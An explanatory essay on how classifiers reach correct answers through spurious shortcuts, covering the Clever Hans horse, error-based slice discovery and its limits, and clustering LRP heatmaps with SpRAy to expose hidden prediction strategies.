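# Finding undesired model behaviour in correctly classified inputs

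## Right answers for the wrong reasons

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a film review, to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog", or "positive" or "negative". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and nobody writes their rules by hand. Instead, developers collect examples, label each one with the correct class, and run a training algorithm that adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The resulting rule fits the examples, but it may not be the one the developers intended. It may rely on something incidental, like a caption in the corner of the picture, and still give the right class nearly every time. Researchers look for this undesired behaviour by examining inputs that the model classifies correctly.

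The usual way of checking a classifier is poorly suited to catching right answers reached for the wrong reasons. Developers split their labelled data into a training set to fit the model, a validation set to compare versions and choose settings, and a test set, held back until the end, to estimate performance on new inputs. They normally split at random, so that all three sets come from the same source and a model that has merely memorised its training examples does badly on the test. But a random split also carries accidental patterns in the data into all three sets. If most of the dog pictures came from one kennel with a green fence, the fence appears in about the same proportion of each set, and a model that relies on it passes the test. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that accuracy then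 stays high throughout model selection and evaluation, and can drop sharply on data without the accidental pattern. Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026), in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, list cases from many fields, including skin-lesion classifiers that respond to rulers in the picture and speaker-identification systems that respond to the microphone.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on a toy task, telling stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance on images that no longer followed this arrangement, because it had learned location instead of shape. At least three rules fit the original images (shape, location,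 and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no test on images of the same kind can distinguish between them.

### The horse Hans

This sort of success is usually named after Clever Hans, a horse owned by a former mathematics teacher named von Osten. In 1904 visitors to a Berlin courtyard could watch Hans answer questions by tapping a forefoot. He appeared to add fractions, read German and know the calendar. That September a commission of thirteen men looked for deliberate tricks and reported none.

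In *Clever Hans* (1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes the controlled tests that came next. With number cards, 98% of the horse's answers were right when the questioner knew the number, and 8% when nobody present could see the card. For addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number in the horse's ear, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when they repeated the sums with the answers known. Tests with large blinders suggested that he relied on sight, since he got 89% right when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not.

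Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten during successful answers. After asking a question, von Osten unintentionally bent his head and trunk slightly forward. When the taps reached the right number, he jerked his head up very slightly, also without meaning to. Pfungst had observers use stopwatches to check whether the jerk came before the horse stopped tapping. He also reported that a questioner could spoil the answers by suppressing these movements and control the tapping by making them on purpose.

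Thousands of people had seen Hans answer correctly, and many concluded that he could think. The tests with blinders and with cards the questioner had not seen showed that he could not do arithmetic. But an observer could also have found the cue while Hans was answering correctly, by watching the questioner instead of the horse's foot.

### One example and its terms

Suppose a fruit wholesaler wants software to sort photographs of apples and pears, and has 500 photographs of each. Most of the pears came from a packing line that uses blue trays, and most of the apples from one that uses white trays.

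| Group | Photographs | Right answers from a rule "blue tray means pear" |
|---|---|---|
| Pears on blue | 490 | 490 |
| Pears on white | 10 | 0 |
| Apples on white | 490 | 490 |
| Apples on blue | 10 | 0 |

The blue tray is a *spurious feature*, a property of the input that correlates with a class in the data but does not make the input a member of that class. A model that outputs "pear" whenever there is blue around the fruit has learned a *shortcut*, a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature. It is right on 980 of 1,000 photographs, and getting right answers this way is called *Clever Hans behaviour*. The twenty photographs that break the usual link between tray and fruit are *counterexamples*. A *group* is the set of inputs that share a class and either all have the spurious feature or all lack it, so this example has four groups. The model's overall accuracy is 98%, but its *worst-group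 accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is zero.

The arithmetic also explains why a model can keep using the shortcut after training. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a group as a pair *g* = (*y*, *a*), where *y* is the class and *a* the spurious attribute. Ordinary training minimises the average loss (a number measuring how wrong the outputs are) over all examples, so each group counts in proportion to its size. In the fruit data, the counterexamples carry 2% of the weight. If tray colour is easier to learn than the outline of a pear, minimising the average loss does little to stop the model from relying on the tray. The worst-group loss is the largest of the four group losses, and it cannot be small for a model that relies on the tray.

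Definitions of a spurious attribute differ on whether it can predict the class. Ye and colleagues require that it does not. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, object that a feature can match the class perfectly and still be spurious, since the strength of a correlation should not determine whether it is legitimate. Their wider definition is more useful for studying correct answers because it covers spurious features that cause no mistakes. If every pear had been on a blue tray and every apple on a white one, the tray rule would have scored 1,000 out of 1,000.

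Finding a spurious feature in a dataset does not establish that a model uses it as a shortcut. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives an example from MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present, but a model trained on MNLI need not use the word. Ravuru and Srivastava edited such patterns out of the text and checked how the predictions changed. They confirmed that BERT, a widely used language model, relied on nine of ten patterns, while RoBERTa, a closely related model trained on the same pairs, relied on six.

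### Judging by outputs and judging by reasons

We can judge a model by its outputs by comparing each predicted class with the label and counting the matches. This is easy and leaves little room for argument, but it cannot distinguish the tray rule from a shape rule on the 980 photographs where they agree. Judging a model by its reasons means asking what in the input produced the output and whether it should affect the classification.

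In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) deliberately introduced a fault into BERT by training it on film-review sentences after removing every negative sentence that contained the word "movie". On the original test sentences containing "movie", the model's accuracy fell to 47.5%, close to chance. The model still correctly classifies a glowing sentence that ends in "movie", so counting errors won't flag that prediction. An explanation of the prediction shows "movie" pushing the output towards "positive", and a reader can see at once that something is wrong.

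The explanation in this case was an *attribution map*, which scores each part of one input by how much it contributed to the model's output. For text, the parts are words or fragments of words. For images, they are pixels or regions, and the scores are usually drawn as a coloured overlay, which is why the map is also called a heatmap or salience map. Another kind of explanation uses *concepts*. A network turns each input into long lists of numbers, and sometimes one entry (a unit) or a particular weighted combination of entries (a direction) tracks a property that a person can name, such as "water" or "stripes". An attribution map for a pear might highlight the area around the fruit without showing whether the colour, the rim or the texture of the tray mattered, whereas a concept could in principle show that it was the colour blue. Neither kind shows directly how the model works, and Pathak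 and colleagues warn that explanation methods often produce attributions that are plausible but misleading.

So far, language models that write out their reasoning have not made all this unnecessary. *R-Align* (2026) examined two models that judge which of several answers is best and give a written rationale, and used a third model to check the rationales. On one benchmark, it found that the rate of "spurious correctness", a right verdict with an unsound justification, was 59.0% for one model and 40.0% for the other. *RFEval* (2026) measured how far a model's stated reasoning governs its answer, and found no reliable relation between this and accuracy after controlling for differences between models and tasks.

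An attribution map is a *local* explanation, which concerns one input. A *global* explanation describes the model as a whole, for instance by generating the image that most strongly drives the output "pear". Local explanations are concrete, but there are as many of them as there are inputs. In the experiment with "movie", fewer than 3.3% of the sentences contained the word, so a developer drawing explanations at random would have to read about thirty, on average, to find one that showed the fault. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2022), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, add that a handful of examples can mislead. For example, a high score for the word "not" in one sentence pair does not show whether the model ignores the context every time "not" appears.

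One way around this is to compute local explanations for a whole dataset and look for patterns among them, usually by clustering. A clustering algorithm takes each explanation as a list of numbers and groups similar lists together, without using labels. In the fruit data, maps that highlight the tray might fall into one cluster and maps that highlight the outline of the fruit into another. A person could then look at a few maps from each cluster.

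### Who decides what is undesired

That person is necessary because no property of the data marks a feature as illegitimate. Steinmann and colleagues use the example of sorting pictures of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. The water in the background is spurious if the task is to classify birds by their own characteristics, but relevant if the task is to classify them by habitat, in which case the bird's shape is spurious. The pictures and labels could be the same in both cases. Asking whether the correlation is real doesn't help either, because some spurious correlations come from careless data collection, like the trays, while others are facts about the world, such as waterbirds spending more time on water.

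Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, a definition that does not depend on what the developer wants. Machine-learning researchers seldom use it. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers and found only 12 that relied on causality. Most of the rest judged a correlation by one or more of four standards: whether it holds on unseen data (44% of papers), is relevant to the task (36%), does no harm (28%), or is one a human would use (18%).

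These standards can conflict, and Bell and Wang give useful examples. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so a model could predict tides fairly well from brightness, even though brightness does not cause them. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 95% of the blond people are women, and models trained to recognise hair colour tend to use gender. Researchers call that spurious because gender is a sensitive attribute, though Bell and Wang doubt that this particular link does much harm. In ImageNet, a large image collection, one picture labelled "tench" shows a person holding up a fish. Only the fish is supposed to count towards the label, partly because ImageNet has no class for "angler".

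Copying people is not a safe standard either. In medicine, as Geirhos and colleagues note, the aim may be to do better than human judgement. People also use context themselves. *Spawrious* (2023) therefore treats reliance on a background as harmful only when the background alone is enough to trigger the class, with no such object in the picture. This test is sensible for photographs of objects but harder to apply to a film review, which has no object to remove.

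The choice of standard matters when searching among correct answers. The available data may not show whether a correlation holds on unseen data, since every available input may obey it. But a person who knows what the task was for can judge from a correct answer alone whether a feature is relevant, provided the explanation is accurate. Software can collect and sort the explanations and list the odd ones first, but the wholesaler still has to decide that trays are irrelevant to the task.

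A model that uses the tray and a model that uses the shape of the fruit give identical outputs on 980 of the wholesaler's photographs. How much can we learn about which feature a model uses from the inputs it gets right, and how far can we trust what we learn?

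## Why a search among mistakes can miss a shortcut

Most tools for finding faults in a classifier start from the inputs it gets wrong. This is reasonable because a wrong answer is a fault whatever its cause, and similar wrong answers often share one cause that a developer can fix. *Error-based analysis* means any search that starts from individual misclassified inputs or from groups of inputs with low accuracy. How well it reveals a shortcut depends on how many counterexamples to that shortcut the data contain.

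### From single mistakes to slices

*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers usually look for undesired behaviour, using a classifier of toxic comments as an example. A developer notices that the classifier labels a few harmless comments about Muslims as toxic, and guesses that it does badly on text about Muslims in general. Every classifier makes some mistakes, so the developer has to test this guess by collecting more comments about Muslims and measuring the accuracy on them. Searching for "muslim" or "islam" misses comments that mention only Turkey or Saudi Arabia, so Yang and colleagues have a language model pick out the relevant comments from the whole dataset.

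*Slice discovery* automates the guess as well. It divides a test set into groups of inputs, called slices, in the hope that some will have low accuracy. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) adds the requirement that the mistakes within a slice should be "wrong for the same reason". Domino, which later work often uses for comparison, approximates this by grouping images with similar content, labels and predictions. It uses CLIP, a separate model trained to match pictures with text, to describe the content.

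Wang and colleagues define "the same reason" through the training data. An influence function estimates how much the loss on a test input *z* would change if the developers removed a training input *z*′ and trained the model again:

I(*z*′, *z*) = ∇L(*z*′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss (how the loss responds to a small change in each of the model's parameters) and H is the matrix of second derivatives. The influences of all training inputs on *z* form a list as long as the training set. The method compresses this list into an *influence embedding*, typically 100 numbers. Multiplying two embeddings entry by entry and adding up the products approximates the influence of one input on the other. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then groups test inputs with similar embeddings into slices. For each slice with low accuracy, the method also finds the training inputs that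 most harm the model's predictions on it. On ImageNet, one slice contained misclassified vine snakes and misclassified analogue clocks. For simplicity, Wang and colleagues searched for harmful images in the test set for this slice, and the most harmful ones all contained a clock hand, which looks rather like a thin snake.

B2T (Bias-to-Text) uses a captioning model to describe the images, then picks out words that are over-represented in the captions of misclassified ones. If captions of misclassified pears often mentioned a white tray, the wholesaler would have a good clue.

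A current example is CB-SLICE (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), a method for concept bottleneck models. These models first predict a list of named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predict the class from that list alone. CB-SLICE uses only the misclassified validation inputs. It sets each concept to present and to absent, measures how much the predicted class probabilities change, and keeps the ten concepts per class that change them most. It then clusters the misclassified inputs by the model's scores for those concepts, and describes each cluster by the concepts that most determine which inputs belong to it.

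Just Train Twice applies the same idea to the training data and moves directly to fixing the problem. It trains a model, gives more weight to the training inputs that the model misclassifies, and trains again. In the fruit example, a first model that had learned the tray rule would misclassify exactly the twenty counterexamples. Giving each of them 49 times the usual weight would make them count as much as the other 980 photographs combined.

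### What mistakes are good for

An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows error-based analysis working well. The task was to sort hand X-rays into five age groups. In separate runs, they added an artificial tag, stripe or blur to every training image from the mid-puberty class and left the test images unmarked. They then searched for slices with at least 25 images and at most 40% accuracy, which required no description of the mark. Each run returned two such slices, and the worst one consisted of mid-puberty images. About 80% of the training images that most harmed performance on that slice were from the mid-puberty class, and so carried the mark.

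A slice's size and error rate also give a rough measure of the harm, so a developer knows which slice to look at first.

Studying a model's mistakes can even correct a developer's theory about which shortcut it uses. Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where about 95% of the birds have the matching background. One slice of misclassified landbirds involved the concept "medium size", and about 94% of the birds with that annotation were waterbirds. The background had been the obvious explanation, but the model correctly classified about 80% of the landbirds on water.

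Both experiments had plenty of counterexamples. According to Wang and colleagues, a major limitation is that the validation data must contain the kind of error one is looking for. They left the test X-rays unmarked, which made every mid-puberty test image a counterexample. If those images had come from the same imaginary hospital as the training images, they would all have carried the tag, and the model would probably have classified them correctly. In the Waterbirds experiment, 199 of the 3,696 validation images (5.4%) were counterexamples.

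### When counterexamples are rare

Suppose a share *p* of all inputs are counterexamples, and a developer draws a validation set of *n* inputs independently. The probability that the set contains no counterexample is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, this is about 0.37, so more than a third of such validation sets could not reveal the fault through mistakes, however severe it was.

If the probability *p* that an input is a counterexample is 0.001, the developer would need about 3,000 inputs for a 95% chance of catching at least one. One counterexample is not much use to a clustering algorithm, and the rule in the X-ray experiment required slices of at least 25 images. Getting 25 counterexamples would take 25,000 inputs on average. If the data collection method excludes counterexamples, *p* is zero and collecting more data the same way doesn't help.

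Overall accuracy is an even blunter instrument. Let e₁ be the error rate on ordinary inputs and e₂ the error rate on counterexamples. The overall error rate is

(1 − *p*)e₁ + *p*e₂

A model with an error rate of 2% on both counterexamples and other inputs has an overall error rate of 2%. If it instead fails on every counterexample, with *p* still at 0.001, the overall error rate rises to 2.098%. In a validation set of 1,000 inputs, the expected number of mistakes rises from 20 to about 21, while chance alone makes the number vary by four or five from one set to the next.

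### When two models agree on everything

If the data contain no counterexamples, two models *f* and *g* can assign the same class to every available input even though one uses the tray and the other uses the shape of the fruit. A model's accuracy, its list of mistakes and its accuracy on any slice depend only on the inputs, their labels and the classes the model assigns, so all of these are the same for *f* and *g*. No procedure that uses only predictions and labels can tell the two models apart, however it groups the inputs.

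Delzer and Bender describe a common version of this, in which a watermark appears in only one of two classes. The correct rule and a rule based on the watermark can then give the same answers on all the data, and differ only on watermarked images of the other class, which the data do not contain.

Adding outside descriptions of the inputs doesn't help either. Domino's CLIP descriptions and B2T's captions depend on the picture, not on the model being examined, so they are the same for *f* and *g*. CB-SLICE uses the model's internal concept scores, but only for misclassified inputs, so it has nothing to cluster if there are none.

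Influence embeddings are a more interesting case, because gradients depend on the inside of the model and could differ between *f* and *g*. Wang and colleagues work out a simplified version that considers only the last layer of the network. There, two inputs land in the same slice when the following product is large:

(*y* − *q*)ᵀ(*y*′ − *q*′) × *x*ᵀ*x*′

In this formula, *y* is the label, written as a list with a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere, *q* is the list of predicted probabilities, and *x* is the network's last internal representation of the input. If the model is confident and correct, *q* is almost equal to *y*, and the first factor is almost zero. The embeddings of all confidently correct inputs therefore lie close to zero, whatever the reasons behind the answers, and K-means, which groups by distance, can barely separate them. The method sorts mistakes well because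 *q* differs more from *y* when the model is wrong, which keeps those embeddings away from zero.

That leaves two ways to tell *f* from *g*. One is to test them on inputs outside the dataset, such as a photograph edited so that the pear sits on a white tray. The other is to examine how each model reaches its answers on inputs in the dataset.

### Nine models with a known fault

Delzer and Bender measured how this plays out in practice. They trained nine image classifiers on data with a known spurious feature, without trying to correct for it, and kept the version of each with the best validation accuracy. The tasks and their spurious features were:

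- Squares: is a small square dark or bright? (brightness of the background)
- Smiling: is the person in the photograph smiling? (how opaque an added watermark is)
- Blond: is the person blond? (gender)
- Camelyon17: does a tissue sample contain breast cancer metastases? (a colour cast that depends on the hospital)
- Follicles: is an ovarian follicle at an early stage or growing? (its size)

Apart from Follicles, which was used unchanged, each dataset had 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the symmetric versions, 98% of one class had the spurious feature and 98% of the other lacked it, much like the fruit. That left two rare groups, each with eight training images and two validation images. In the asymmetric versions, only one class was skewed, so there was one rare group of the same size. The test sets were larger. Averaging the accuracy over the four groups gives rare and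 common groups equal weight.

| Model | Training: worst group | Validation: overall | Validation: worst group | Test: average of groups | Test: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 100.0% | 97.5% | 0% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 100.0% | 92.0% | 0% | 68.1% | 12.0% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 12.5% | 94.0% | 0% | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 100.0% | 77.5% | 0% | 59.4% | 1.0% |
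| Blond, symmetric | 100.0% | 92.0% | 50% | 72.7% | 38.2% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 100.0% | 89.0% | 50% | 76.2% | 40.6% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 100.0% | 99.0% | 0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 100.0% | 88.5% | 50% | 75.4% | 42.1% |
| Follicles | 49.4% | 89.3% | 54.2% | 72.5% | 48.1% |

(For the asymmetric Camelyon17 model, Delzer and Bender print a worst-group validation accuracy of 0.5%. This must be a misprint for 50%, because 0.5% is incompatible with the average over groups that they give beside it.)

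The symmetric Camelyon17 model is the most alarming case. It classified 99.0% of the validation images correctly, the highest of the nine models, but only 55.3% of a test set with equal numbers from each group, which is barely better than guessing. Its 0% accuracy on the worst validation group is based on only two images, and a model with a true accuracy of 50% on that group would get both wrong a quarter of the time. Its 9.2% accuracy on the worst test group is a much more reliable estimate because the test set had 1,700 images per group.

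The validation mistakes did contain some clues. The Camelyon17 model made two mistakes in 200, and the group averages imply that both were counterexamples. By the same arithmetic, counterexamples made up four of the five mistakes on symmetric Squares, four of the twelve on symmetric Smiling, and two of the sixteen on symmetric Blond. A developer who studied the two Camelyon17 mistakes closely might have noticed the colour. But two images are hardly enough to show a pattern, and a developer who sees 99% validation accuracy has little reason to study them. The few informative mistakes are even harder to pick out when the model also makes ordinary ones.

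Delzer and Bender had another way to confirm what the model had learned from Squares. Two numbers define each image, the brightness of the square and the brightness of the background, so they could generate images for every combination and plot the model's output. In the symmetric version, the boundary between the classes depended almost entirely on the background. In few real tasks are counterexamples this easy to generate.

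### Mistakes that disappear in training

The training set is larger than the validation set and contains more counterexamples, but seven of the nine models classified every training image correctly, which left no mistakes to search. On symmetric Squares, the model correctly classified 100% of the images in its rare groups in training, but only 1.8% of those in the worst rare group in the test.

It did this by *overfitting*, which means fitting details of particular training examples that do not carry over to new ones. A large network can apply the tray rule to 980 photographs and memorise the other twenty. The shortcut will still cause mistakes on new pears on white trays, but the network no longer makes any mistakes on the training data for a search to find.

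A fully trained first model may leave Just Train Twice with no misclassified examples to upweight. The first model's training therefore has to stop early, after the network has picked up the shortcut and before it has memorised the exceptions. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, points out that researchers usually choose the stopping point using validation data that already have group labels. A developer who does not suspect the fault does not have those labels.

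Memorisation can also hinder a repair when the counterexamples are known. Delzer and Bender tried Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only the last layer of the network on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. They took this set from the training data, and in most cases the model already classified all 32 images in it correctly. The loss was close to zero, so the retraining changed very little. They expect images kept out of the original training would have worked better.

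### Bringing the difference back without explanations

If memorisation hides the mistakes, one remedy is to prevent it. In *FACTS*, Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues worry that a search among failures may miss groups that a model has memorised without understanding. They first train a deliberately limited model by adding a heavy penalty on large parameters to the loss. This model has little capacity to memorise exceptions and tends to learn the simplest rule available. They choose the penalty size for which the model's probability for the correct class varies most within each class. A wide spread suggests that the model classifies one part of the class easily and fails on another.

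In an experiment on photographs from NICO++, each of six classes was paired with its own context 95% of the time. A standard model's training accuracy differed by only 0.001 between inputs that followed this pattern and counterexamples. With the penalty, the difference was 0.23.

FACTS then clusters the validation images within each class, using CLIP's description of the content and the limited model's scores for all the classes, and ranks the clusters by accuracy. For each group of counterexamples, Yenamandra and colleagues measured what share of the top ten images in the best-matching cluster belonged to that group. On NICO++, the share was 62% for FACTS and 27% for Domino. On Waterbirds, where each class has only one such group, both methods got 100%. Replacing the full scores with the predicted class reduced FACTS's share on NICO++ to 38%. Yenamandra and colleagues suggest that the full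 scores contain information about counterexamples that the model classifies correctly, which would mean that some of the useful signal was in the correct answers.

FACTS assumes that the spurious feature is easier to learn than the class itself. If pears were easier to recognise by their outline than by their tray, the limited model would use the outline, and its mistakes would be oddly shaped pears. Even if this assumption holds, the limited model's mistakes show only that the data contain a shortcut. They don't show whether the original model, which the developer wants to check, uses it.

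Kumar takes the original model after training, blurs each training image and records whether the predicted class changes. The idea is that a prediction based on a rule shared by thousands of images should survive some damage to any one of them, whereas a memorised answer depends on the details of its image and should change easily. The method needs no group labels or stopping point, and it takes two predictions per image.

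On Waterbirds, the blur changed the prediction for 70.7% of the landbirds on water and 69.6% of the waterbirds on land. For birds on their usual backgrounds, the figures were 7.3% and 3.5%. Kumar gives no training accuracy, but describes a stage at which counterexamples can no longer be told apart from other images by their loss. If the loss was near zero on both, the model classified practically all of them correctly, and a search among training mistakes would have found almost nothing.

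The method flagged 462 images, of which 169 were counterexamples. This was accurate enough that retraining with more weight on the flagged images raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups. These results come from one dataset, one training run and one strength of blur.

I don't consider the memorisation explanation settled, though, because there is a simpler one. Blur removes the fine detail of a bird but keeps the colour of the lake behind it. Any model that uses both the bird and the background would then rely on the background, so its prediction would change for a landbird on water but stay the same for a waterbird. If the spurious feature were a small watermark, blur would destroy it, and predictions might change for the ordinary images instead.

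The argument about *f* and *g* does not apply to either method, because FACTS trains another model and Kumar tests on altered images. But both still look for counterexamples within the data, and they would find none if every pear in it were on a blue tray.

### Clusters with high accuracy

Grouping inputs by the model's reasons does not require finding a counterexample. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind, which clusters attribution maps, as promising. But they object that it is not slice discovery, because there is no reason to expect it to produce a low-accuracy cluster.

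A search for clusters with low accuracy can miss a shortcut that gives correct answers. If every pear is on a blue tray, the cluster of pears that the model recognises by the tray will have an accuracy of 100%, so the search will pass over it even though the wholesaler needs to see it. For a list of the model's worst failures, a method built for that purpose is the better choice.

Most of the birds in NICO++ appear on grass. FACTS found a cluster of birds on water with 21% accuracy and a cluster of birds at sunset with 22%. It also found a cluster of birds on grass with 100% accuracy, which Yenamandra and colleagues say a developer can easily filter out because its accuracy is so high. This makes sense for their purpose of finding the exceptions. But the shortcut works on the birds on grass, and a developer whose data had no birds on water or at sunset would have only those images in which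 to find it.

Without low accuracy to flag suspicious clusters, a person has to look through clusters of correct answers, most of them probably harmless, and judge which reasons belong to the task. The clusters also have to form, which Delzer and Bender found hard to achieve on several of the datasets in the table.

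## Clustering heatmaps of image classifiers

Heatmaps suit clustering because each one is a grid of numbers, and a program can measure the distance between any two grids of the same size. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used this to build Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which clusters the heatmaps of all the pictures in one class. Each cluster may represent a *prediction strategy*, a pattern of reasons that the model uses for many inputs.

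### From a prediction to a heatmap

SpRAy makes its heatmaps by *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP). A neural network consists of layers of units, and each unit computes its value, called its activation, from a weighted sum of the activations in the layer below. LRP starts from the output for one class, such as the score for "horse", and works backwards. At each layer, it divides the relevance of a unit among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

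Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit *j* in the upper layer, and zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit *i* in the lower layer to unit *j*, usually the activation of *i* times the weight of the connection. For example, if a unit has a relevance of 6 and two units below contributed 2 and 1 to it, they receive relevances of 4 and 2. The relevance of a unit that feeds into several others is the sum of what it receives from each.

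For any unit *j*, the fractions add up to one, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. When the procedure reaches the pixels, their scores add up to the output that it started from:

Σₚ Rₚ = f(x)

This property, called *conservation*, means that an LRP heatmap divides the score among the pixels. A gradient-based heatmap instead shows how the score would change if the pixels changed slightly. LRP scores can be negative for pixels that counted against the class.

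Positive and negative contributions to a unit can nearly cancel, which brings the denominator close to zero and makes the shares very large. Researchers therefore use variants of the rule that add a small constant to the denominator or treat positive and negative contributions separately. The heatmap depends somewhat on this choice. Conservation only guarantees that the shares add up, so removing a pixel with a large share of the relevance might still make little difference.

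### From heatmaps to clusters

SpRAy first shrinks the heatmaps, which speeds up the comparison and makes the results more robust. Lapuschkin and colleagues divided each heatmap into a 20 × 20 grid and added up the relevance in each cell, which left 400 numbers per picture. Grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 gave similar results.

The next step is to measure how similar each pair of heatmaps is. A common formula is

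sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the two shrunken heatmaps. The similarity is 1 for identical heatmaps and falls towards 0 as they differ, and σ sets how quickly it falls. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a simpler measure, with a similarity of 1 if either heatmap is among the *k* nearest neighbours of the other and 0 if not. They set *k* to the logarithm of the number of pictures.

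The similarities form a table S. Let dᵢ be the sum of row *i*, and let D be the matrix with these sums on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The *graph Laplacian* is then

L = I − D⁻¹S

where I is the identity matrix. (SpRAy uses a symmetric version that has the same eigenvalues.) To understand what L does, give each heatmap a number vᵢ. Multiplying the list of numbers by L gives

(Lv)ᵢ = vᵢ − Σⱼ sᵢⱼvⱼ / dᵢ

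Given a list with one number per heatmap, L replaces each number with that number minus a weighted average of all the numbers, in which the most similar heatmaps count most. An eigenvector of L is a list that L only multiplies by a constant, called its eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is zero, every number in the list equals the weighted average for its heatmap.

If all the heatmaps have the same number, each number equals its average, so L always has at least one eigenvalue of zero. If the heatmaps form two groups with no similarity between them, one group can have the number 1 and the other the number 5. Each number still equals its average, because the average includes only heatmaps from the same group, so L has a second eigenvalue of zero. In general, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups.

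Real groups usually overlap a little, which makes the extra eigenvalues slightly larger than zero. Counting the small eigenvalues before a sudden jump, known as the *eigengap*, then gives the number of clusters. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate this with random points drawn around four centres, each two units from the next. There was a clear gap after the fourth eigenvalue when the standard deviation around each centre was 0.2 or 0.4, but at 0.8 the groups overlapped so much that no distinct gap remained.

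An ordinary clustering algorithm such as K-means can then assign each heatmap to a cluster, using the heatmap's entries in the eigenvectors. SpRAy displays the result with t-SNE, an algorithm designed to plot each heatmap as a point in two dimensions while keeping close neighbours close. Clusters tend to appear as separate groups of points, but the distances between groups mean little, so the plot is better for browsing than for deciding how many clusters there are.

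### Six correct predictions

Suppose a model correctly classifies six photographs of horses, three of which have a copyright tag in one corner. To keep the arithmetic short, we can reduce each heatmap to two numbers: the share of the relevance on the animal and the share on that corner. The remaining relevance is on the background.

| Photograph | Relevance on the animal | Relevance on the corner |
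|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 (tag) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 (tag) | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 6 (tag) | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If σ = 0.3, then 2σ² = 0.18. The squared distance between heatmaps 1 and 2 is 0.01, so their similarity is exp(−0.01/0.18) = 0.95. The squared distance between heatmaps 1 and 4 is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28, so their similarity is 0.0008. The most similar pair from different halves of the table, heatmaps 3 and 6, has a similarity of 0.018, while every pair from the same half has a similarity of at least 0.89.

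The six eigenvalues of L are 0, 0.012, 0.961, 0.965, 0.987 and 0.987. Two are close to zero and the third is much larger, which indicates two clusters. The eigenvector for 0.012 has entries close to 1 for photographs 1 to 3 and close to −1 for photographs 4 to 6, so it separates the two groups as expected.

The model's accuracy is 100% in both clusters, but a person who looks at one heatmap from each will notice that the model relied on a piece of text to classify half of these horse images.

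### The horses of PASCAL VOC

The example follows a real case. PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers on 20 classes of object. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined two classifiers on it. One was a neural network trained first on ImageNet and then on PASCAL VOC. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of the picture and feeds the summary into a linear model. The two performed almost equally well on horses. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks horse photographs above the rest, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

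The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's often highlighted the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag there, because they came from the same online collection of horse pictures. Apparently nobody had noticed the tags in almost a decade of using the photographs. When Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out of a photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network was hardly affected. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier classified the car as a horse.

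SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps into four clusters. One had relevance on the horse and rider, and another had it on wooden hurdles and other surroundings of a riding event. The other two both showed the tag, one in upright photographs and one in wide ones. The tag probably produced two clusters because it landed in different cells once the heatmaps had the same shape.

Clustering the photographs themselves would not have helped. Their largest eigengap came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single cluster, presumably because the tag covers so few pixels. The network's heatmaps also formed a single cluster, which is the desired result.

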